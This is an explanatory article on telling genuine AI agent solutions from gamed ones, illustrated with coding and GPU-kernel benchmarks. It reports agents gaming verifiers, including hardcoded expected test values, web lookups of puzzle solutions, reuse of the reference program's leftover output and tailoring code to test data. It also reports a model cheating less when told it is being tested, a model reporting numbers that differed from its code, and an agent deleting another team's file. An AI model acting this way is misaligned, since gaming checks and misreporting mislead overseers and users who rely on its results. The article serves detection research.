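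A few very long runs inflate the standard deviation, so a cutoff set some number of standard deviations below the mean can fall below zero steps, and no run would be flagged as too short. A cutoff set as a fraction of the median, such as a quarter, works better because it stays above zero.

Two runs can take nearly the same number of actions but do very different work. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two attempts to fix a one-line bug in Django, a web framework. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, made a single edit and tested it. GPT-4 took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

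### Short runs that passed by luck

A very short passing run may result from carelessness rather than gaming. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench tasks. They scored each run against a map of known routes to a solution, which they built by merging several other passing runs on the same task. The score reflected how much of the map the run covered and how well it progressed from exploring the code to editing and testing it.

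They classed 122 of the passes (10.7%) as lucky, meaning that the patch passed despite a weak process. These runs fall into five groups:

| What happened | Runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fix that the agent never tested | 19 | 3.2 |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 | 12.1 |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 | 15.5 |
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 35.6 |
| Long, unfocused search | 5 | 50.4 |

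The partial fixes are the closest to gaming, because the agent left out work that the tests didn't check. They averaged 12.1 steps, not much below the valid approaches' 15.5, so step count would be a poor way to tell the two apart.

The quick fixes are outliers, but 17 of the 19 came from Claude Opus 4.6, so a rule that flagged very short runs would mostly have detected that model's tendency not to test. Skipping tests also doesn't prove that a fix is bad. One agent in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data solved 78% of its tasks while using only 0.1% of its steps for testing.

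Five passing runs on a single task, a bug in the Requests library, show how little the count reveals:

| Steps | Model | Assessment by Sahoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lucky: edited the code but didn't test it |
| 6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Lucky: incomplete |
| 11 | GPT-4o | Ideal |
| 28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Solid, but explored more than it needed to |
| 34 | GPT-4.1 | Lucky: kept rereading and searching files |

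Sahoo and colleagues report that in the six-step run, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library's source code. That would be odd in a run of any length, because a run can't fix the bug without changing that code. Either the tests accepted the unfixed code or the record is missing an edit.

A real fix needs at least one edit, whichever model makes it, so a run with no edits falls below the minimum. A higher minimum is hard to set because one shell command can search, edit and test, and a model that remembers a popular library may go straight to the faulty line.

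About 53% of all passes followed an unconventional but orderly route, which Sahoo and colleagues call efficient but atypical. Even some of the lucky passes were sound. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, then fixed it and tested the fix, all in 14 steps. The run got a low score mainly because it covered only 11% of the map. Sahoo and colleagues attribute such cases to gaps in their maps, and excluding these cases lowers the share of lucky passes to 9.4%.

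The total also depends on when the agent stops. GPT-4.1 needed to change one line in Django, and the tests passed at step 43. It kept exploring until step 100 and used 2.6 million tokens, 77 times the average for the quick, untested fixes. A reviewer should measure how much work a solution took by counting the steps up to when the agent wrote it.

### Shortcuts that add tool calls

Looking up an answer also takes tool calls. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of shortcut at the security company Dreadnode by giving 22 models 23 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. In each puzzle, the agent has to break a code or exploit a faulty program to find a secret string, called a flag. The agents had web access, and the verifier checks only whether the flag is right.

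When the prompt didn't forbid cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Of all the cheating runs under this prompt, including failed ones, 96% involved searching the web for published solutions. The effect on the number of tool calls depends on when the agent searches. An agent that searches immediately avoids most of the work, while one that searches after running out of ideas adds the search to work it has already done.

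Two runs show the difference:

- Claude Opus 4.8 analyzed a program for about 37 messages, recognized the puzzle as one from a 2023 contest and searched for it by name. It downloaded the organizers' solutions and had the flag by message 50.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a web server's access rule. At message 217 it searched for a solution and found one that put a double slash in the web address. It then solved the puzzle.

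The average run in the study had about 111 messages and 56 tool calls. The first agent had its answer in less than half that many messages, and the second needed about twice as many. A rule that flagged short runs might have caught the first but would certainly have missed the second.

The median cheating run began to cheat 42% of the way through, though some agents started in their first steps and others in the final quarter. Ghosh, by contrast, found early cheating. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent can see a wrong test as soon as it opens the test file, while an agent with a hard puzzle doesn't know at first that it will get stuck.

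Long runs are also harder to review. The LLM judge that Kouremetis and colleagues used missed more cheating in transcripts of over 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious commands and search terms, and people resolved the remaining disagreements between the program and the judge. A reviewer who read only the short runs would skip the ones where an LLM judge is more likely to miss cheating.

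### Which runs to compare

A fair comparison uses runs of the same task by the same model, with the same effort setting, agent software, tools and instructions.

Pooling call counts across tasks can mislead because gaming is often most common where honest work takes longest. On one Cybench puzzle, 86% of the models tried to cheat when the prompt allowed it, and on another none did. Suppose an easy task takes 20 calls honestly and 10 with a shortcut, while a hard one takes 100 honestly and 60 with a shortcut. If 1 of 10 passes on the easy task is gamed and 9 of 10 on the hard one, the gamed passes average 55 calls and the honest ones 28. The combined figures make gamed runs look about twice as long, even though gaming saves calls on both tasks.

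How short a normal run is depends on the model and its software, because agents have fixed habits. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that one agent running Claude 3 Opus made its first edit immediately on every task, while another running Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about the tenth step, however large the fix was. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' data, successful runs by SWE-agent had nearly three times as many steps as successful OpenHands runs on the same benchmark, so an ordinary OpenHands run would look suspiciously short by comparison.

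The effort setting changes both how much a model reasons and how often it games the verifier. In the train puzzles from the first section, GPT-5-mini gamed the verifier only at the higher settings. A reviewer who pooled responses from all the settings and flagged those with the fewest tokens would probably have picked mostly honest low-effort ones.

Judging whether a run is abnormally short requires several earlier runs for comparison, because the same model can take different approaches on different attempts. If ten runs of a task took between 24 and 41 calls, an eleventh that passes after 7 is worth reading, but one that passes after 22 isn't.

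Even this comparison fails if most runs are gamed. In Dreadnode's study, 8 of GPT-5.4's 10 passes involved cheating when the prompt didn't forbid it, so an honest pass would have been the exception. On five puzzles, no model passed honestly under that prompt.

The reviewer then needs runs in which the shortcut is unavailable or at least discouraged. On one of those five puzzles, all six passes under the original prompt involved cheating, but five of six were clean under a prompt that threatened automatic failure for cheating. Cutting off web access would be more reliable, since some models searched despite the threat. If a model then needs 40 calls for a puzzle it had solved in 12, the reviewer should check what the web calls returned in the shorter run.

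## How often are such outliers legitimate?

The share of outliers that are legitimate varies across tasks, because it depends on how often honest work produces extreme results and how often models game the verifier. METR reports a "very high false-positive rate" for its two ways of finding gamed runs but gives no figure. Suppose a threshold flags half of the gamed solutions and 2% of the honest ones. About 19% of the flagged solutions would be legitimate at the gaming rate of NVIDIA's kernel benchmark, and about 85% at o3's rate on HCAST.

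Even when nobody cheated, an outlier may not be a real improvement. A slow reference program, a faulty task or a noisy measurement can make an ordinary solution look exceptional.

### An honest result that beat the expert

In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports tests of the model, Anthropic describes an outlier that it calls legitimate. Claude had to speed up a C++ program that trains a neural network and took about 20 seconds per iteration. It made the program 7 times as fast, compared with 4 times for the human baseline, and all the tests still passed. Claude used standard changes, such as spreading the work over several processor cores and reading memory in a better order.

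Claude gamed the tests later in the same run. It kept optimizing until some of them failed, and instead of going back to the fast version, it added code that checked for two of the test's settings and overwrote the wrong results with the expected values. This version took about 82.5 seconds per iteration, roughly four times as long as the original program, so a reviewer looking for extreme speed would have flagged the legitimate fast version instead.

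### Slow reference programs

Lin and colleagues wrote the reference programs in NVIDIA's benchmark to be readable and portable, not fast, and warn against treating them as a strong baseline.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* describes false speedups above 1000×, but it also reports a final speedup of 1101× that appears to be genuine. Its agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote three kernels for operations in DeepSeek's language models. The team compared them with PyTorch references and with FlashInfer, an established library of kernels for running language models. The last column is the agents' speedup divided by FlashInfer's, so it is approximate.

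| Operation | FlashInfer vs PyTorch | Agents' kernel vs PyTorch | Agents' kernel vs FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 47× | 93× | 2.0× |
| Sparse attention | 10× | 181× | 18× |
| Token selection | 52× | 1101× | 21× |

Most of the mixture-of-experts kernel's 93× speedup comes from the slow reference, since an existing library was already 47 times as fast as the reference. The other two kernels are outliers even when compared with FlashInfer.

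The room for improvement also differs between groups of tasks. According to *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the official baseline on two groups of tasks in NVIDIA's benchmark, 29 times as fast on a third and 38 times as fast on the fourth. A 20× speedup would therefore be about twice the physical limit for a typical task in the first two groups, but well within the limit for a typical task in the fourth.

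### Work that the input makes unnecessary

The token-selection kernel in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* gets much of its speed by skipping unnecessary scoring. The operation scores the tokens in a text and returns the positions of the 2,048 with the highest scores. If the text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, the operation must return all of them, so it doesn't need the scores, but the PyTorch reference calculates them anyway.

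Every text was short enough for the shortcut in 69 of the 128 test cases, with speedups of 477× to 5,366×. In the other 59, at least one text was longer, and the speedups were 107× to 756×. The shortcut is legitimate because it gives the right positions for any text that short, whatever the scores would have been. The kernel takes about 2 microseconds on the shortest texts, close to the time needed to launch any kernel, so a rule that flags times this short would produce a false alarm.

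The evidence for the speedups above 100× is weaker than the evidence for the smaller one. The team measured the larger speedups on its own GPU, and no person reviewed the code, though the agents had instructions not to cache outputs. Organizers of a kernel-writing contest evaluated only the mixture-of-experts kernel and measured a 1.71× speedup over FlashInfer, somewhat less than the 2.0× that the team's own figures imply.

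### Tasks with a constant answer

When METR tested models on KernelBench in early 2025, it removed 45 of 250 tasks that it considered faulty. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab puts the number at 43. Some of these tasks have the same answer for every input. One kind applies softmax to a list of *n* numbers and then takes the mean. Softmax outputs positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A kernel that writes 1/*n* without reading the input is extremely fast and always correct.

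Other faulty tasks made it easier for wrong programs to pass. METR removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because KernelBench accepted errors of up to 0.01. A kernel could therefore pass by returning zeros, although zero wasn't the correct answer. Such a kernel would be an outlier like the first kind, but only the first kind would be legitimate.

Some tasks had outputs that were only nearly constant. METR gives the example of subtracting 2 from every number and then applying ReLU. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, about 98% of them are below 2, so nearly all the outputs are zero.

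Large speedups remained after METR removed the faulty tasks. On 5.4% of the problems, or about a dozen, the best solution from any of its agents was at least 6.5 times as fast as the reference, and the highest speedup was 30×. METR removed one result by hand and excluded 17 solutions that used several streams. Most of the remaining large speedups are probably legitimate, but METR doesn't report a separate verdict on each.

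The Stanford lab repaired tasks where it could and replaced the rest. In one kind of task, an earlier step averaged the data down to a single number, and softmax then turned that number into 1. The lab put the steps in a more sensible order. It also changed recurrent networks so that they receive the information they carry from one step to the next as an input, instead of keeping it between calls.

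The lab kept some operations that METR had objected to, because they occur in real software or test unusual cases. The repaired benchmark may therefore still allow large shortcuts that are legitimate.

### Runtimes of a few microseconds

Some legitimate improvements look larger on very small tasks, where starting a kernel takes longer than running it. Suppose a reference launches three kernels, each with 5 microseconds of start-up and 1 microsecond of work. It takes 18 microseconds in total. A program that does all the work in one launch takes 8 microseconds, a speedup of 2.25×. If each of the three kernels had 1,000 microseconds of work instead, the same change would save 10 microseconds out of 3,015, a speedup of 1.003×.

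Small tasks are also more sensitive to noise. A random delay of 10 microseconds in the reference would make a 13-microsecond task appear to take 1.8 times as long, but would add only 0.1% to a task of 7 milliseconds. METR ignores speedups of 2% or less because of such noise.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lengthened other tasks besides the ReLU one. The runtime of a task that adds up numbers rose from 0.015 to 5.41 milliseconds, and that of a batch of matrix multiplications rose from 0.104 to 8.47 milliseconds. These changes should remove many legitimate outliers without anyone reviewing a program.

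### When the verdict depends on the rules

Whether a cache of stored results is legitimate depends on how often inputs repeat in real use. Suppose a calculation takes 10 milliseconds and looking up a stored result takes 0.1. A timing test that always repeats its inputs would show a 100× speedup. If only half the inputs repeat in practice, the average time is about 5 milliseconds and the real speedup is about 2×.

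*Agentic Kernel Optimization* forbids caches that recognize a repeated input and reuse its output. If a speedup depends on a cache that would also work in real use, the agent must report the speed with and without stored results.

Lin and colleagues flagged 589 submissions, 259 of them for lowering precision, which some tasks allow. If all 259 were acceptable, the gaming rate would fall from 14.5% to 8.1%. The disputed rule against lowering precision could therefore change the measured rate by almost half, though the true effect is probably smaller.

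KernelBench tests each kernel on inputs of one size. METR published a kernel by OpenAI's o1 with a speedup of 2.19×, and comments in the code describe it as specialized for arrays with 256 rows. Such specialization is ordinary engineering if the task fixes the input size, but users who expect a general replacement for the PyTorch function might find the kernel slow or wrong on other inputs.

**Some outliers break rules that the verifier doesn't fully enforce.** One RE-Bench task allows only a small set of PyTorch operations, but its scoring program doesn't catch every violation. Models often used forbidden operations and got very high scores. METR left this task out of its list of gamed tasks because it couldn't tell whether the models were cheating or had forgotten the rule. The score is invalid in both cases, though the difference matters for judging a model's honesty.

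An LLM judge doesn't remove these disagreements. Gabor and colleagues found their judge highly effective in unambiguous cases, but people disagree about the ambiguous ones. The task's instructions should therefore state whether inputs may repeat, how much precision is required and which input sizes the program must handle.

### How often models game their tasks

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the latest comparison across many models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each model cheated. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

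The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives more of the tracker's results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These rates cover more than verifier gaming. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but the agent violated a boundary and may not have fooled a verifier.

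Two models that cheat at the same rate on one benchmark can also cheat at very different rates on another. Gray Swan found the same rate for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30% in environments designed to tempt models to cheat.

Fable 5.2 also cheats less when told that it is being tested. In one environment, it took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. Published rates may therefore understate cheating on work that a model doesn't recognize as a test. peralice also had Fable 5.2 speed up a function in the software library NetworkX, a task from another benchmark. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailored its code to the test data.

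Reviewers can also mistake gaming for a false alarm. Fable 5.2's explanations looked honest, so peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged some of the model's runs. A closer reading showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported.

Estimates for a single benchmark vary too. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37.1% of Cybench passes, and they contrast this with two earlier audits. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and the Meerkat study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different runs, and NIST's figure is a share of all logs, not only successful ones, so the gap doesn't show that the earlier reviewers missed most of the cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models cheating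 when it tested them on cyber tasks. This shows that cheating is widespread among models, but not how often each one cheats.

The rate can also change while agents work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested agents that repeatedly revise their code to improve a score. It counts an optimization as reward hacking if the visible score improves but performance on hidden tasks doesn't. The share counted as reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Across its experiments, the share was 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. This definition includes changes made in good faith that happen to work only on the visible tests, so the share of deliberate gaming is probably lower.

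Agents also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested six leading models and told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any other agent's work, 33% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

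### From a gaming rate to a share of false alarms

The positive predictive value of a threshold depends on three numbers:

positive predictive value = *g* × *r* ÷ (*g* × *r* + (1 − *g*) × *f*),

where *g* is the share of solutions that are gamed, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of honest solutions that the threshold flags. The following calculation is illustrative. It assumes a recall of 50% and an *f* of 2%, which nobody has measured for these task sets.

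With 10,000 solutions and NVIDIA's gaming rate of 14.5%, 1,450 solutions are gamed and 8,550 are honest. The threshold flags 725 of the gamed solutions and 171 of the honest ones, so 81% of its flags are correct. With o3's rate of 0.7% on HCAST, 70 of the 10,000 solutions are gamed. The threshold flags 35 of them and about 199 honest ones, so 15% of its flags are correct.

The table applies the same threshold to other gaming rates. METR found gaming more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, which implies a rate of about 30% on RE-Bench.

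| Setting | Solutions gamed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on HCAST | 0.7% | 15% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan | 0.8% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Gray Swan | 4.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan | 8.0% | 68% |
| NVIDIA's kernel benchmark | 14.5% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Gray Swan | 18.6% | 85% |
| o3 on RE-Bench | about 30% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gray Swan | 62.8% | 98% |

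At a gaming rate of 3.8%, half the flags are false alarms, and at lower rates most flagged solutions are honest. In Vaid's networks, flags at the same threshold would be correct about 95% of the time for agents with a cheating neighbor and 34% of the time for the others.

Most of these rates count all runs, including failures, while a reviewer usually screens only solutions that passed. If gamed runs pass more often than honest ones, gaming is more common among passing solutions than among all runs, and the positive predictive value is higher too.

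The positive predictive value also depends on the assumptions about the threshold. Slow references and faulty tasks produce more honest outliers. If the threshold flagged 5% of honest solutions instead of 2%, the positive predictive value would fall from 81% to 63% on NVIDIA's benchmark and from 15% to 7% on HCAST. The assumed recall of 50% may also be too high, since many gamed solutions have ordinary runtimes. With a recall of 25% and *f* at 2%, the values would be 68% and 8%.

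When gaming is rare, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every case. Suppose a check catches only 5% of gamed solutions but flags just 1 in 10,000 honest ones. If 0.7% of solutions are gamed, about 78% of its flags would still be correct. A carefully calculated speed-of-light bound might come close to this, but a fixed speedup threshold would be unlikely to, because honest speedups vary so much.

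False alarms take a lot of time to review when the code is long. At a positive predictive value of 15%, a reviewer has to read between six and seven flagged solutions, on average, to find one that is gamed. The agents in *CompoundingKernel* write kernels with a median length of about 7,000 lines, so finding one gamed kernel of that size would mean reading roughly 47,000 lines.

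## How can a reviewer tell a clever solution from a faked one?

Most faked solutions depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as the values in the test data, the order in which programs run or the harness's clock. A reviewer can change one of these conditions and see whether the solution still gives the right answer at the same speed. A failure shows the result is unreliable, but not whether the model cheated or made a mistake. A pass rules out only some kinds of fake, so a reviewer still has to read the code in the hard cases.

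### Seven checks in order of cost

| Check | What it can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Run it on new input values | Answers that fit only the test data | Copied reference outputs, false timings |
| Run it twice on the same input | Output read from leftover memory | A fake that gives the same answer every time |
| Run it before the reference | Reuse of the reference's output | A fake that doesn't need the reference |
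| Time it from a separate process | Patched clocks, hidden streams | A program that really is fast because it skips work |
| Run it on larger inputs | A runtime that doesn't grow with the work | Lowered precision |
| Read the code | Special cases, unused kernels, deleted features | Disguised code, subtle errors |
| Ask an expert | Subtle errors, broken task rules | Very little, but each program can take hours |

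The first three checks take a few extra seconds of GPU time. A separate clock and larger inputs usually require changes to the harness. Lin and colleagues use random inputs and an LLM judge, and they also run each kernel in its own process.

### New inputs

*KernelBench-Verified* creates its hidden tests by multiplying the original inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. Large numbers expose overflow, small ones expose careless division, and negative ones expose programs that assume positive inputs. The negated inputs caught the most failures. The hidden tests changed the results on 14% of the benchmark's problems, although some of those failures were ordinary numerical errors.

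Random inputs can miss a fault that a targeted input would expose. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined three generated kernels for each of KernelBench's simplest tasks, using OpenAI's o3-mini to look for possible flaws and write a test for each one. The tests showed that KernelBench had overestimated the kernels' correctness by 31%.

Zeng and colleagues generate test inputs only when they grade a program, and they use different inputs to check correctness and speed, so the program can't pass by returning stored answers.

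A reviewer can also ask the model for a new solution without showing it the test data. *KernelBench-Verified* did this for the four hacks that passed its hidden tests, and none of the new kernels contained the old shortcut. This suggests the models had tailored their code to the tests. But a model that confuses rows and columns once might get them right on a second try by chance.

### Swapping the order: Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

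Testing with new inputs can't expose a program that copies the reference's output, because the reference has just calculated the right answer for those inputs too. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system has several language models write kernels, then improve on the best ones.

Sakana claimed speedups of 10× to 100× for common PyTorch operations, according to Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) report a median speedup of only 1.34× across the 250 KernelBench tasks. They also published more than 17,000 kernels that had passed their correctness check, so outsiders could test them.

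Twitter user main_horse measured one kernel that Sakana had credited with a 150× speedup and found that it ran three times slower than the reference. The two measurements differ by a factor of 450, far too much to be noise.

main_horse also ran the kernel and the reference in both orders. The kernel passed when the reference ran first, but failed when the kernel ran first. An honest kernel should pass in either order, so this one was probably reusing the reference's output, which was still in the GPU's memory.

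KernelBench's harness also ran the reference first, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that some kernels passed this way without calculating anything.

Swapping the order may not expose this trick if an earlier test has left the same answer in memory, so a reviewer should start a new process for each order. Tam and colleagues prevent the trick by keeping the reference's output in memory until the check is over.

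Sakana had looked for cheating before the announcement. According to Halfacree, the company had thrown out some early results because the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues also tested their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial code. Neither check reliably catches this reuse, because the leftover answer is correct for any input and a kernel that fails to write its output can look like ordinary code.

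Sakana's accounts differ on how often the exploit worked. In the paper, Sakana credits main_horse with helping to find the exploit and says that it avoided the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". In a later statement, which Halfacree quotes in a February 24 update, Sakana says "in a number of cases" and adds that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized, said it had made the harness more robust, and promised to revise the paper.

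The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports the drop from 3.13× to 1.49× mentioned earlier, which occurred when the team excluded faulty tasks from a new set of results. The team excluded more than 40% of the 200 tasks it had used, most of them only because a language model considered the reference program inefficient. Much of the drop may therefore come from removing legitimate speedups over slow references.

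The revised paper also shows two kernels, with speedups of 51× and 124×, as examples of cheating. Both use the kinds of shortcuts described earlier, one when multiplying by a diagonal matrix and the other when taking the softmax of a single number. They give the right answer for any input values, so rerunning them wouldn't reveal a fault.

### Repeating the run: Wafer's 104× kernel

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that the company's agent wrote for AMD's MI300X chip. The kernel finished in 0.02 milliseconds, 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch, on a task that required multiplying matrices and applying softmax to the result.

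Wafer's staff became suspicious because the kernel looked impossibly fast. By their count, the multiplication needed about 34 billion operations, so the kernel would have had to run at roughly ten times the chip's peak rate for 32-bit arithmetic. They reran their existing checks, and the kernel passed.

The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of a small, fast type of memory, 256 more than the chip allows. The software on the machine ignored the error, so the kernel ran and returned garbage.

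The garbage passed because the tolerance was too loose for this task. Softmax produced 16,384 positive numbers that added up to 1, so a typical value was about 0.00006. The harness accepted errors of 0.001, about 16 times as large, so even a list of zeros would probably have passed.

Wafer's harness already ran each kernel several times to look for hidden streams, but it compared only the runtimes. The company added a check that every run on the same input gives exactly the same output. The faulty kernel fails this check because the contents of the memory it reads change from run to run.

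The check would miss a kernel that returned the same wrong numbers every time. It can also reject a legitimate kernel that adds numbers in a varying order, because rounding then changes the last digits. A reviewer should look at the size of the difference before calling such a kernel fake.

Wafer calls this case reward hacking, but the agent may have miscounted the memory. A newer version of AMD's software will not run the kernel.

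### An outside clock and larger inputs

A clock in a separate process is useful only if it times the right function. Zeng and colleagues confirm that the function they time is the one the software library calls. They also run the submitted code under an account that can't read the expected outputs.

Huang and colleagues time a whole language model, which also makes stored answers harder to use. Each kernel's output goes into the next calculation, and the data changes over thousands of calls, so a stored answer would probably damage the model's output.

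Running a program on larger inputs can expose skipped work, because the reviewer can predict how the runtime should grow. An accurate clock won't reveal skipped work, and neither will timing the program on a second GPU, which mainly rules out noise.

When a kernel multiplies two square matrices by the standard method, doubling their width and height requires eight times as many operations, so a kernel that took 1 millisecond should now take about 8. If it still takes 1 millisecond, it probably isn't doing the multiplication. The reviewer needs to base the expected time on the algorithm in the submitted code, because a better algorithm's run time may grow more slowly. The inputs also need to be large enough that start-up time doesn't hide the growth.

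Changing the input size slightly can be just as informative. GPT-5.5's fake ReLU skipped the work only at the tested size, so with one more row the answers would still have been correct, but the runtime would have jumped from almost nothing to normal.

Honest kernels can also do badly at new sizes. Lange and colleagues found that some of their optimized kernels lost speed on inputs of other sizes, while others kept their gains. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a GPT-5.5 kernel that has a 2.2× speedup and a main loop that always covers 64 channels, the number in the task. The kernel would give wrong results with 65 channels, but a fixed loop lets the compiler produce faster code, and human engineers use the same technique. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the task promised a fixed size.

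### LLM judges, held-out tests and file edits

Gabor and colleagues compared three automatic ways of finding gamed programs with human review. Their benchmark, EvilGenie, has 154 hard programming-contest problems, and the agents could read and edit the test files. The researchers ran held-out tests (30% of each problem's tests, up to ten), had LLM judges read the final programs, and checked whether the test files had been edited. People then reviewed 27 suspicious cases.

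Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests either rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. The judge's figures in the table cover 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code. People classed 12 of those runs as gamed. The other two rows also include runs by Google's Gemini CLI.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge, clear problems | 1 false alarm, no known misses |
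| GPT-5 as judge, ambiguous problems | 2 false alarms, 2 misses |
| Held-out tests | 14 runs failed only these tests, and 7 of them were gamed |
| File edits | 6 runs changed or deleted test files, and 1 of them was classed as gamed |

About three-quarters of GPT-5's flags were correct, and it found more than 80% of the known gaming. The true recall may be lower, because people didn't read every program that the methods passed.

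Held-out tests did little to separate honest programs from those that relied on guesswork. Three programs that relied on guesswork passed every test, visible and held-out. Of seven others that failed only held-out tests, three relied on guesswork, three were correct but too slow, and one missed an unusual case. The last four were honest, and each failed only one held-out test, so a reviewer should be more suspicious of a program that fails several.

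The tests are still a cheap first filter. On the clear problems, no program with hardcoded answers passed all of them.

Watching for file edits was even less useful. In five of the six cases, Gemini deleted the test files after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it removed the time limit from the test script, but its program was correct anyway. This method also can't detect answers that a model writes into its own program.

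Contest programs are short, which probably makes them easier to judge. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's results for GPT-5 on longer tasks, where 18 of 789 runs were gamed. METR's judge missed 16.7% of the gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest ones. At those rates, it would have caught 15 gamed runs and flagged about 35 honest ones, so about 30% of its flags would have been correct.

### When judges disagree or contradict themselves

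A second judge reduces false alarms but can cause misses. For *KernelBench-Verified*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read the 453 fast kernels that had passed the hidden tests. Claude flagged 14 and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, but they agreed on only six. Human reviewers confirmed four of these as hacks and accepted the other two, including the kernel with the fixed loop.

Most of the kernels that only GPT-5.5 flagged differed from the reference in rare cases, such as undefined numbers. The eight that only Claude flagged used incorrect algebra, with errors small enough to pass the tests. A reviewer who checked only the six kernels that both models flagged would have accepted those eight faulty ones.

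Two judges can also agree and be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a sample of mostly difficult cases, people gave the same verdict as the judges in 18 of the 23 cases (78%) where the judges agreed. The majority vote in HackDetector, which Shetty and Jain use for GSO, reduces random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

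A judge's explanation may contradict the verdict. *Prefix Sum with Odd-Positive Masking*, by the GitHub user aaronjohnson, describes a METR challenge in which people write a fast kernel and Claude Opus reviews it for reward hacking. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, the same user recounts adding a standard setting that can reduce time spent waiting for memory. Claude's written review called the kernel legitimate and found no evidence of reward hacking, but the system flagged it for reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard.

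The kernel processed about 423,000 elements per second, slightly fewer than the user's baseline of about 430,000, so its speed was not suspicious. This is one participant's account, and the cause could be a fault in the software that reads the judge's answer. A reviewer should read the judge's explanation before rejecting a solution.

### A triage example

To see how much expert time the checks might save, suppose 1,000 solutions pass the verifier and 20 of them are gamed. As in the previous section, a cost threshold flags half of the gamed solutions and about 2% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 10 gamed solutions and about 20 honest ones.

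The other assumptions are also illustrative:

- An expert needs two hours per solution.
- New inputs expose two gamed solutions, and each of the next four checks exposes one more.
- No honest solution fails these five checks.
- An LLM judge then reads the remaining programs and is right three times out of four, close to the results on *BAITBENCH*'s difficult cases.

| Step | Solutions left | Expert hours left |
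|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold | 30 | 60 |
| New inputs | 28 | 56 |
| Repeated run | 27 | 54 |
| Swapped order | 26 | 52 |
| Separate clock | 25 | 50 |
| Larger inputs | 24 | 48 |
| LLM judge | 8 | 16 |

The five automatic checks save only 12 hours because they can't clear an honest solution. They leave 24 solutions, 20 of them honest. The judge saves 32 hours by clearing 16 of the 24, but one of those 16 is gamed. The expert reads the remaining eight and finds the other three gamed solutions.

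The whole process catches nine of the 20 gamed solutions. The threshold misses ten, and the judge clears one that the threshold flagged.

The reviewer could also run the automatic checks on the 970 solutions that the threshold didn't flag. If the checks work equally well there, they would expose six of the ten faked solutions that the threshold missed. But if 1% of the 960 honest solutions fail a check, for example because of rounding, that adds about ten false alarms and 20 hours of expert time.

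## Does the signal last once training acts on it?

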